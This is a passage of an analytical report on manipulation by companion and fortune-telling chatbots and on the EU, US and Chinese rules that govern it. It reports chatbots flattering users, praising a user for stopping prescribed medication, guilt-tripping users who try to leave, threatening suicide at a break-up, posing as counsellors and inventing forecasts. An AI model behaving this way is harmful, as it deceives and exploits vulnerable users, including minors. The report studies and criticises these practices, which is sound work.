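Participants rated how valid each prediction was on a scale of 1 to 7. The baseline group, women with a bachelor's degree who had received good news, gave the AI prediction about 5.1. Attributing the prediction to astrology instead lowered the score by 0.66 points, while attributing it to a personality test made no clear difference. Bad news lowered the score by 1.19 points, nearly twice as much as attributing the prediction to astrology.

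People who said they were familiar with the sources were no better at resisting the predictions, and neither were people with a more analytical style of thinking. The more analytical people believed the predictions slightly more, although that result could be chance. Participants who believed in the paranormal found the AI prediction more convincing. Those one standard deviation above average for such beliefs rated it about 0.4 points higher.

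Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition" and note that people who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI one. That correlation isn't very surprising, because a woman who considers herself a rational investor would agree with three texts that all call her one. The experiment is better evidence that attributing a statement to a machine doesn't make people suspicious of it. It can't show how people respond when they know a statement is generic, because the researchers told participants this only afterwards.

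Older research on the Barnum effect comes closer to testing that. In Snyder's experiments, people were less impressed by a stock personality sketch when they knew it was true of people in general. They still mostly agreed with it, which is reasonable if it was true of most people. Checking can help more than this knowledge does, as it did when Simon Willison compared ChatGPT's reading with the few notes it was based on, but that comparison would be much harder for a user with years of saved conversations.

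### Spotting a manipulative reply

General knowledge about AI may not help people recognise manipulation either. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven short scenarios in which a user wrote to a chatbot. For each scenario, they had participants compare a neutral reply with one containing a dark pattern, then asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

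Thirty-one participants noticed unrequested product recommendations, and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 objected to a reply padded to prolong the exchange, and 17 to excessive flattery. Many who missed these patterns took them for normal chatbot behaviour. In another scenario, a chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking prescribed medication, and one participant called the reply "heart-warming".

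Thirty-one participants also recognised what the study calls simulated emotional and sexual intimacy. But that scenario involved a chatbot playing a Disney princess who became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. It is much easier to see that something is wrong there than to judge a message like "I missed you."

The participants should have been well placed to recognise manipulative patterns. All were between 18 and 29 and used chatbots regularly, and many had studied computing or related subjects. They also had a neutral reply for comparison and a researcher asking about manipulation, which people chatting at home do not have. With only 34 participants, the true share of similar people who would recognise flattery could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Shi and colleagues found no clear link between how well people said they understood AI and how many patterns they recognised.

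Experience of a particular trick seemed to help more. A participant who had once asked for product advice and received "random Amazon links" was immediately suspicious of the recommendations in the study. Another had seen ChatGPT invent references and recognised the same problem in a scenario about academic sources. This evidence comes from a few interviews, but the pattern makes sense. A person can know how a language model works without recognising flattery aimed at her, and she may not think to look for it.

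Some participants who recognised a manipulative pattern still accepted or even preferred the reply because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Defenders of adult choice can fairly argue that these people decided for themselves. That argument is reasonable when the chatbot is only paying a compliment, but a user who is praised for stopping her medication may be harmed even if she enjoys the praise.

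### Reminders that a companion is not human

Knowing that a companion chatbot is not a person doesn't stop people from becoming attached to it. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT, found that most Replika users reported emotional connections as strong as those with people, or stronger, while remaining aware that the chatbot was artificial. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt less lonely even when they knew they were talking to an AI.

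Some places, including New York and California, require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, criticised this approach in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their argument that reminders will do little for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to, because those people already know what it is.

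They also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. The study of the chatbot Day offers some support for the claim about why people confide. Four of the 22 participants said that Day's lack of judgement helped them open up, and one found certain things easier to say to an AI than to someone who might turn up in his class the next week. These responses show that knowing Day was a machine encouraged disclosure, but they don't show that being reminded of it would encourage more.

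The researchers also warn that reminders could cause distress. Some people who get support from a chatbot are saddened that it isn't human, and Laestadius says that reminding an isolated person of this may make them "feel even more alone". A reminder could also encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join a chatbot companion in its world, the researchers warn. One young person expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide. That death is a reason to be careful about the wording and timing of reminders, but the article doesn't indicate that a reminder prompted the message.

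These arguments are slightly at odds, because it is hard to see how a reminder could either protect or hurt users who already know that a companion is artificial. Probably, people can know something without having it in mind. Everyone watching a horror film knows that it is fiction, but a caption saying so every ten minutes would still spoil it. A reminder might interrupt a conversation that has run too long, or it might arrive just as someone is describing a bereavement. The researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of the best wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence. Their paper presents an argument rather than trial results, so it doesn't settle whether reminders do more good than harm.

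A chatbot can be honest about being a machine without becoming less appealing. Several participants in the Day study disliked the chatbot's claims to have made coffee or eaten lunch. One wished Day had admitted it couldn't eat, because the pretence had made her less immersed in the conversation. For a user like her, an admission from the chatbot itself might make a companion more enjoyable, but it would do nothing to reduce attachment.

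Knowing that a chatbot is a machine can also give a user false confidence. One student told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, who might have thought less of her. She said that Day could take her secrets "to the grave". She was right that Day wouldn't judge her, but people had access to the transcripts. The researchers had warned participants about this, asking them to talk as though they were in a coffee shop where anyone might overhear. Another participant recognized the risk, saying that the AI wouldn't judge her but "the Internet would judge me".

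### Knowing what the chatbot is for

That participant was thinking about the people behind the machine, and a user of a commercial companion would also need to think about what those people want. The closest test came at the end of the Day study, when Yun and colleagues showed participants the goals and profiles that had guided their conversations. All 22 saw Day differently afterwards. One woman concluded that it had been "the mastermind of our conversation", and three people laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence Day.

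Twelve wanted more control, such as a way to tell Day not to dig so deeply when they were tired. Others were unmoved, including a woman who said that nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. One man thought he would rather not know, since he would be "constantly thinking about it" and looking for hooks in every message. His reluctance is understandable, but users would have to look for hooks to protect themselves from them.

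The test has two large gaps. Participants learned about Day's goals only after their last conversation, so the researchers could not see whether knowing them earlier would have made people leave sooner or confide less. Those goals also served a research project, which is less likely to make people suspicious than a company's wish to sell subscriptions. Knowing about the company's interest might help, since De Freitas has said that curiosity hooks work less well when people perceive an intent to manipulate them. But noticing that intent in a message is different from reading about a business model in advance, so the effect may not carry over.

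### What an "entertainment only" label adds

Many fortune-tellers protect themselves with a notice that their readings are for entertainment only, and an AI service could easily do the same. The table compares what a user would learn from such a notice with the evidence on whether each kind of knowledge protects users.

| What the user knows | Nearest test | Result | Does the label tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|
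| It is a machine | Loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues | People still felt comforted | No, but she usually knows |
| A statement is generic or invented | Stock sketches presented as true of people in general | People were less impressed but still mostly agreed | Only as a general warning |
| The company gains if she stays | Yun and colleagues' disclosure of Day's goals | People saw Day differently, but later behaviour is unknown | No |

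The label is a weak warning because it applies equally to everything in the reading. In the *Bazi* reading about a job in another city, the fear of failure came from the user's saved notes, but the model made up the forecast. "For entertainment only" covers both, and if she recognises the fear as true, she has reason to think the label is just a legal formality. A note saying that the fear came from a conversation in March and that the forecast was made up would be much more informative. Character.AI's old notice that everything its characters say is made up was clearer than an entertainment label, but it also applied equally to every sentence.

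Lin and colleagues doubt that brief disclaimers such as "for reference only" have much effect, though they did not test one. Their interviews offer some support. Most participants already regarded AI fortune-telling as harmless entertainment or comfort, so a disclaimer would have repeated what they believed, yet some of the group delayed a resignation, a competition or an investment after a reading.

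A label could still help a newcomer who takes the readings literally, and it costs almost nothing. But a label alone can't support the argument from consent, because it doesn't tell her that the company has an interest in keeping her there. Researchers could test whether that information matters by repeating the experiment with the companion Jessie and telling half the participants beforehand that the company earns more when they stay. If the informed participants left sooner after a curiosity hook than the others did, a company that defends its product by saying that users know what they are choosing would have good reason to give users that information too.

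## What the law forbids and what it would require

New York's first law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human. In October 2026 the state adopted another law, which from January 2027 will prohibit chatbots from telling a 15-year-old that they missed her. Lawmakers elsewhere have also moved from requiring disclosure to restricting how chatbots behave. But several of the stricter rules have not taken effect, and the most specific ones in the European Union are only proposals.

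### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to AI in general. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, point out that the EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions.

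Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulation. A German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

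Under the Act, the distortion must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

The Act's ban covers distortion that is only an effect, although the word "purposefully" seems to require someone who intends to manipulate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, and the Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the harm. A plea to stay could therefore break the law whether a product manager wrote it or a model generated it without anyone noticing. On this point the Act is closer to Joshi and colleagues, who count unintended dark patterns, than to philosophers who think manipulation requires a manipulator.

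Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. The same conditions about distortion and harm apply. A 14-year-old qualifies by age, but a lonely adult may not qualify, because the preamble's examples of a specific social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

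In De Freitas's audit, a companion chatbot answered a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" A regulator could call this reply manipulative or deceptive, because it is false and plays on guilt. It would be harder to show that the reply distorts a user's behavior. In the experiment with the companion Jessie, people stayed only 26 seconds longer when Jessie claimed to be hurt than when it gave a neutral goodbye. Half a minute of unwanted chat is not significant harm either, so Article 5 almost certainly does not forbid sending an adult this reply on its own.

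Pleas repeated every night for a year might be different. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, which do not bind the courts, harm can be psychological as well as physical or financial, and small harms can add up. A regulator would still have to show that the pleas had caused harm or were likely to, and no trial has yet followed users of companion apps closely enough to establish that. Article 5 is more likely to apply to the Character.AI persona that threatened suicide when a young woman tried to break up with it. The threat put obvious pressure on a serious decision, and it frightened her.

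Privacy law has been easier to enforce. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the owner of Replika, €5 million for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and for failing to check ages. The authority did not have to prove that the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

### The KIDS Act proposal

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission published a proposed law that would lower the threshold for harm to children. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* ("The EU KIDS Act targets overly friendly AI chatbots") reports that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

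Article 14 would require companies to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Companies would have to assess the risks before release, and all but small companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. If a chatbot sits inside a social network or game, the company could not switch it on automatically or encourage minors to use it.

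Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, this rule would not require significant harm, but somebody must still predict which designs are likely to create dependence. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, shows why this is difficult. He imagines a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but weeks of them could lead the child to rely on the companion instead of on people. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

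A company that took the duty seriously would want a months-long trial with minors, but asking parents to enrol a child in a study of whether a product makes children dependent would be awkward. The main trials of warmth and memory used adults. Without better evidence, companies and regulators would probably rely on a list of suspicious features, such as jealousy, pleas to stay and claims to be irreplaceable. Such a list would be crude, but it would cover several of the farewell tactics.

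Roeingh sees another gap in Article 14, which does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can produce clinging behaviour. This may matter less than he fears, because a company that must prevent a behaviour has to change the training, the instructions or the filter on the replies, and the law does not need to specify which.

The KIDS Act would generally bar children under 13 from holding social media accounts, but it would let them use chatbots and companions if a parent enabled and controlled access. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* reports that members of the Parliament had proposed a stricter rule for companions, with a minimum age of 16 unless parents agreed.

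Relying on parents has an obvious weakness, since they can't supervise conversations they don't know about. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in helping their children with AI. A tool that required a parent's approval before the first conversation would at least make the parent aware that the child was using it.

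Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the proposal would rely on existing regulators. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would handle chatbots, and those that enforce the Digital Services Act would handle social media. She also describes Article 9, which would ban designs likely to encourage compulsive use, including mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or lose benefits. Replika's rewards for logging in every day for a week are a mild example of such a mechanism, but Article 9 covers social media and video platforms, so a regulator would have to pursue a companion chatbot under the rules for chatbots.

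### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

Adults would gain more from the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. In April, Goutbeek (2026) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, had argued that existing EU rules were insufficient for AI companions and made three proposals for this law.

Article 10 of the proposal, its central rule on dark patterns, would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Digital Services Act, already in force, uses similar wording but applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. A private chat with a companion chatbot may not count as an online platform, but Article 10 would still apply because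 it covers every trader with an online interface.

Article 10 also does not require significant harm, so a farewell tactic would be much easier to challenge under it than under the AI Act. Replika's reproachful deletion screen is plainly part of an interface. It is less certain whether a sentence the model generates in the chat counts as part of one, because lawmakers developed these rules with buttons and menus in mind. A court could reasonably hold that a company "operates" its interface through whatever the chatbot writes there, but companies would contest that.

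The proposal includes a blacklist of designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. If the Commission added emotional pleas to users who are leaving, there would be no need to argue over whether those pleas count as manipulation.

The proposal's test for vulnerability would also cover more people than the AI Act's. It includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement could well qualify, and a bad break-up might. The broader test would help the woman whose chatbot used her empty Sundays to sell her a subscription. The proposal's article on personalised advertising would help her less, because it protects minors and restricts the use of sensitive data such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits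 vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in that article.

Addictive design was among the problems that led to the proposal, and some of its rules cover spending inside apps. Traders would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in a virtual currency that users buy. In products aimed at minors or known to attract them, such currencies would be off by default and need a parent's approval. These rules would affect companion chatbots that sell tokens, including any that, like BIMOBIMO, make users pay to finish an argument.

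The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements. But Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the law enters into force.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The main federal legal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, using separate tests for deception and unfairness.

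A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Replika's app store listing, which promised that the app "genuinely cares about you", might be challenged as deceptive. The claim surely matters to someone choosing a companion. But the company could answer that no reasonable customer takes it literally, and US law tolerates that kind of exaggeration. Most Replika users in the research knew that the companion was artificial. A promise that the app helps with anxiety would be easier to test and therefore riskier.

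A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Each part of this test is hard to meet for a farewell tactic. The injury is usually a few lost minutes, the user can close the app, and many users enjoy the product. The FTC's 1980 policy statement also says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A lawyer could argue that attachment makes the injury hard to avoid, since a user who feels guilty about leaving isn't as free to leave as a shopper is to walk past a display. That argument needs evidence about attached users, and so far most of that evidence comes from interviews.

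In January 2025, advocacy groups filed a complaint with the FTC that accused Replika of deceptive marketing and of encouraging emotional dependence. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they design characters and how they test for harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to conduct studies, not to accuse companies of wrongdoing, and can obtain internal records that outside auditors lack.

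### What the states have done

State legislatures have moved faster. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states this year, and 16 states with new chatbot laws by the end of July. The states acted despite a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws. The order exempted child safety, which gave several states a reason to focus on minors.

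The early laws mostly require notices and crisis procedures. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. An earlier version of the bill also restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

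New York's 2025 law is similar. According to the New York State Senate, a company must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, direct the user to crisis services, and remind users that they are talking to an AI at least once a day and in chats lasting more than three hours. The daily reminder applies to adults too. There is reason to doubt that such reminders protect people who already know this.

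Connecticut's law and companion chatbot laws in eight other states will take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these nine laws with those of New York, California and Hawaii. It identifies four common subjects: disclosure, safeguards for minors, crisis procedures and a ban on passing a chatbot off as a licensed professional. The laws differ a good deal in which products they cover and what they require, so a company with one national product may end up following the strictest state's rules.

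California has since adopted a second law, SB 1119, signed on 10 September. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Companies generally must also take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, assess risks and submit to independent audits, so one that has made a proper effort can show a regulator evidence of it.

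### New York's list for minors

New York's new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in late October, is blunter. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Some of these bans are uncontroversial, such as those on promoting suicide or producing sexual material. Others cover ordinary features of companion chatbots. The chatbot may not suggest that it experiences human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. It may not flatter, make emotional appeals or give personal opinions, and it may not ask about the user's feelings unless responding directly to a prompt.

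Nearly every farewell tactic in which the chatbot claims to be hurt would break these rules, but a curiosity hook, the tactic that kept people talking longest, might not. "By the way I took a selfie today" suggests a body, and so probably a human, but "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" does little to suggest either. The law forbids optimising engagement only where this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

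The New York law would probably treat two of the three sentences in the earlier table differently from most accounts of manipulation. "I missed you" clearly breaks the law if a chatbot sends it to a minor. "I remember your interview is tomorrow" probably breaks it too, because the chatbot is using something personal that the user said in a previous session, though no account condemned this sentence by itself. Most of the accounts condemned "The cards show he will come back", but the law is aimed at relationships, and the sentence matches nothing on its list unless a court decides that it is a personal opinion.

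The definition covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it includes general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots and research or technical assistants are exempt if they can't respond on other subjects. JCOTS supports a similarly broad definition, concluding that separating companions from other chatbots that people use for company isn't meaningful for policy.

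The law also affects adults, who get the same restricted chatbot as minors unless they prove their age. A company may provide the twelve features only after checking that the user is not a minor, and it can't rely on the user's word. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies must offer several ways of checking, at least one of which doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the data afterwards.

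Each violation can cost up to $25,000. If every message counted as a separate violation, sending a single plea to 1,000 minors could cost $25 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) collects the main objections to New York's rule. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or forbidden flattery. It also points out that the law might punish a single unexpected sentence, since a feature counts as unsafe if it produces one "at any point". Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording raises free-speech concerns. Brinsa thinks some of the objections are fair and contrasts New York's rule with California's, which gives companies a process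 to follow.

While the bill was pending, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that it would effectively end AI tutoring that adapts to the student. That seems exaggerated. The limit on memory covers health, well-being and "matters personal to the user", which need not include a pupil's trouble with fractions. The objection is stronger for a pupil who freezes in exams, since that is plainly a matter of well-being and a good tutor would want to remember it. CCIA also warns that minors may move to foreign or underground companions. Some probably will, though the same objection could be made to most rules that protect children.

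### Whether a chatbot should forget what a child told it

New York and the EU both want to restrict how chatbots use what minors have told them. Both face the objection that such restrictions could keep a chatbot from recognizing that a minor is in danger. If a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday evening that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks it which painkillers are strongest, a chatbot that can't use Monday's conversation may treat her question as one about headaches and answer it.

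Article 14 of the KIDS Act would stop chatbots, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. As Roeingh explains, the Commission's reason is that lasting memory lets a system gather sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. The proposal makes an exception where the information is needed for safety, so the chatbot could take Monday's conversation into account.

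To use Monday's disclosure on Tuesday under the exception, the company must have kept it, and must have kept or examined many other conversations to know which ones matter. The rule is meant partly to stop companies from building up files on children, but the exception would give them a reason to keep such files. A narrow record, such as a warning that a child may be at risk, would hold less than a full transcript, but it would also be among the most sensitive facts a company could store about her.

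New York's rule has no explicit safety exception. A chatbot may not use personal or health information that it obtained more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session, and the law doesn't define a session. Brinsa repeats the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what he said to warn him. A careful company could have the chatbot mention peanuts to every child who asks about the bar, but no general warning works as well for a suicide risk.

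The law's defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that the new law states it doesn't override the 2025 one, which requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. A court might read that duty as permission to remember a crisis. But companies may not want to risk $25,000 on that reading, and a one-sentence amendment would remove the uncertainty.

The restriction also covers less than its supporters have sometimes suggested. In a summary, its sponsor's office at the New York State Senate refers to "storing and use of data", but the final text restricts only use. This leaves a large gap in privacy protection, because a company could keep years of a child's confidences as long as the chatbot did not use them.

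The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports limiting warmth more than limiting memory as a way to reduce attachment, at least in adults. Lawmakers could reasonably act without waiting for trials on children, and the privacy case for the rule doesn't depend on those trials. But Article 14's ban on simulated relationships has better support than its limit on memory, which is also more likely to cause harm if the safety exception fails.

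### Lawsuits, and what happens to the chats

Courts may settle some of these questions before the new laws do. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the attorneys general allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

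The states still have to prove these allegations, but their theory is simpler than most arguments about manipulation. If a company said its product was safe for children and knew it wasn't, a court could find deception without deciding whether the chatbot's sympathy was real or whether anyone had become dependent on it.

Families have sued under product-liability law. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

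Character.AI's bankruptcy raised a different problem, because when a chatbot company fails, its records become part of what it has to sell. Those records can include the kind of secrets that a student in the Day study thought a chatbot could take to the grave. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected in November to a sale that would include users' conversations. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

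Based on the old figure of 20 million monthly users, the winning bid comes to about $1.60 per user for the whole business. The chats account for only part of that, perhaps a small part. They can still be very valuable to a new owner who wants to keep the users, because many would feel that a companion with no memory of them was a different companion. But transferring the chats also gives a company the users never chose a record of what they said when they were lonely.

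US bankruptcy law offers some protection if a company's privacy policy promised not to pass on personal data. The court must give extra scrutiny to a sale that would break the promise, and it appoints an ombudsman to advise on privacy. Many privacy policies avoid this scrutiny by allowing transfers when the business is sold, in a clause that users who trusted a companion chatbot to keep their confidences probably did not read.

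### China's rules on humanlike AI

China has gone furthest in regulating companion chatbots for adults. Its rules on humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026, ban inducing emotional dependence in users of any age, whereas the KIDS Act would protect only minors.

A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 would forbid companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence and extreme emotion, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and companies would need separate consent before training models on users' sensitive conversations.

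The draft also required emotional companions to offer an easy way out and barred them from obstructing users who want to leave. This is the most direct rule against farewell tactics in any of these regimes. It covers a chatbot's plea to stay whether or not anyone intended it, and a regulator could test compliance as De Freitas did, by saying goodbye a few hundred times.

The same approach requires a good deal of surveillance, because a company must continuously analyse a user's moods and habits to notice that she is becoming dependent. A less scrupulous company could use the resulting profile to keep her talking. European and American critics of chatbot memory would find that hard to accept. The rules have also been in force for only about five months, which is too short to show whether people have become less dependent or are just dismissing the pop-up that appears every two hours.

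### Fortune-telling

Fortune-telling law is much older and mostly concerns money. In 2002 the companies behind the "Miss Cleo" psychic hotline settled with the FTC, agreeing to cancel about $500 million in customers' charges and pay $5 million. The FTC alleged that the companies had advertised free readings and then billed people for them, so it did not need to prove that Miss Cleo couldn't predict the future.

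New York's penal code does cover the claim itself. Charging to tell fortunes, or to answer personal questions with pretended occult powers, is a misdemeanour there, except in a show "solely for the purpose of entertainment or amusement". That exception helps to explain the familiar entertainment notice on psychics' websites. A company that charges New Yorkers for AI tarot might want the same protection, though it is far from clear that a private reading about someone's former partner is a show. Someone who pastes a *Bazi* prompt into a free chatbot pays no fee, so the offence is unlikely to apply.

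Such laws may also conflict with free speech. In *Nefedro v. Montgomery County* (2010), Maryland's highest court struck down a county's ban on fortune-telling for payment. The county argued that the trade was inherently fraudulent. The court answered that some fortune-tellers believe what they say and some customers enjoy it. It added that the county could use ordinary fraud law against fortune-tellers who cheat. On this reasoning, a state could punish a tarot app that deceives customers into paying to lift a curse, but probably could not ban AI horoscopes.

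The case also points to a legal risk for New York's chatbot law. A rule against chatbots giving minors "personal opinions" restricts speech by its content. If a court decides that a chatbot's output is protected speech, the state will have to justify that restriction more carefully than its rule on age checks. The Florida judge's early ruling in the Garcia case shows that this protection is not certain.

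### Disclosure, design, harm or age

The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026. The last column shows how each would apply to a companion chatbot that says "Please don't go, I'll be so lonely" when a user tries to leave.

| Rule | Status | Main target | Whom it protects | The plea to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Harm | Everyone | Forbidden only if significant harm is likely |
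| FTC Act, Section 5 | In force | False claims and harm | Consumers | Hard to challenge |
| California SB 243 | In force | Disclosure and crises | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Allowed |
| New York's 2025 law | In force | Disclosure and crises | Everyone | Allowed |
| China's rules | In force | Design | Everyone | Forbidden if it induces dependence |
| New York's 2026 law | Adopted, applies from January 2027 | Design and age | Minors, and anyone whose age is unchecked | Forbidden |
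| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Design and age | Minors | Forbidden if dependence is likely |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Design | Consumers | Probably forbidden |

Disclosure rules cost little, and enforcing them doesn't require a definition of manipulation. But they don't prevent emotional pleas, since a chatbot can disclose that it is a machine and later tell the user that it will be lonely.

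Rules based on harm avoid punishing companies for kind words that hurt nobody, but they apply only when someone has been hurt or is very likely to be. Emotional dependence develops slowly and has many causes, so a regulator who waits for proof may act years after the product has changed. JCOTS draws that lesson from social media and recommends legislation now, although it admits there is little evidence of general causal links between particular features and harm. It prefers rules about design to rules about content, and favors transparency that would let researchers gather better evidence.

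Design rules can apply earlier, but they also forbid some harmless things, as New York's ban on remembered interviews does. The Digital Fairness Act comes closest to the middle view because it would allow a warm chatbot and forbid a manipulative one, but regulators and courts would have to tell the two apart.

Age is the most popular dividing line because of the argument that adults should be free to choose for themselves. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying methods that failed with social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Age checks also require adults to prove their identity or have their age estimated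 before they discuss their private lives with a company.

An age cutoff of 18 also doesn't match the evidence very closely. Most of what researchers know about farewell tactics and attachment comes from adults, including the woman who second-guessed her decision to delete Replika and the one who paid to win back a chatbot boyfriend. In New York, the new law would protect adults like them only until they proved their age.

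## What designers can do, feature by feature

For now, how a companion chatbot treats an adult depends mostly on the team that builds it. Joshi and colleagues end their report on dark patterns with advice for such teams on privacy, autonomy, emotional manipulation and money. Many of their suggestions would be easy to build. It would be harder for a company to judge how much each one would reduce usefulness or revenue, and the researchers don't estimate this.

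### What to remember

A memory system is hard to defend if it saves whatever the model rates as interesting and keeps it where users won't look. Joshi and colleagues recommend collecting only what the service needs, and asking users before using personal details for anything else, such as personalisation or training. A woman who mentions her divorce while asking for help with a letter to her landlord hasn't agreed to let the chatbot bring it up in a later conversation.

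Users who had to approve every note would tire of this, though, and soon click "yes" without reading. A team could save practical details automatically and ask once, at the end of a personal conversation, whether to keep any of it. Some users will say no and later have to explain something like their mother's illness again.

Users also need to see what the software has kept, because they may not notice how much they disclose. Akbulut and colleagues say users should be able to easily find and redact what they have shared. Switching memory off and deleting it should be separate controls. Joshi and colleagues describe a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the whole chat history. Stories like this could discourage people from changing their privacy settings. Letting users undo a deletion for a month would help someone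 who wipes a companion's memory after a bad evening, but the company would hold the data for a month longer.

### Showing where a personal remark comes from

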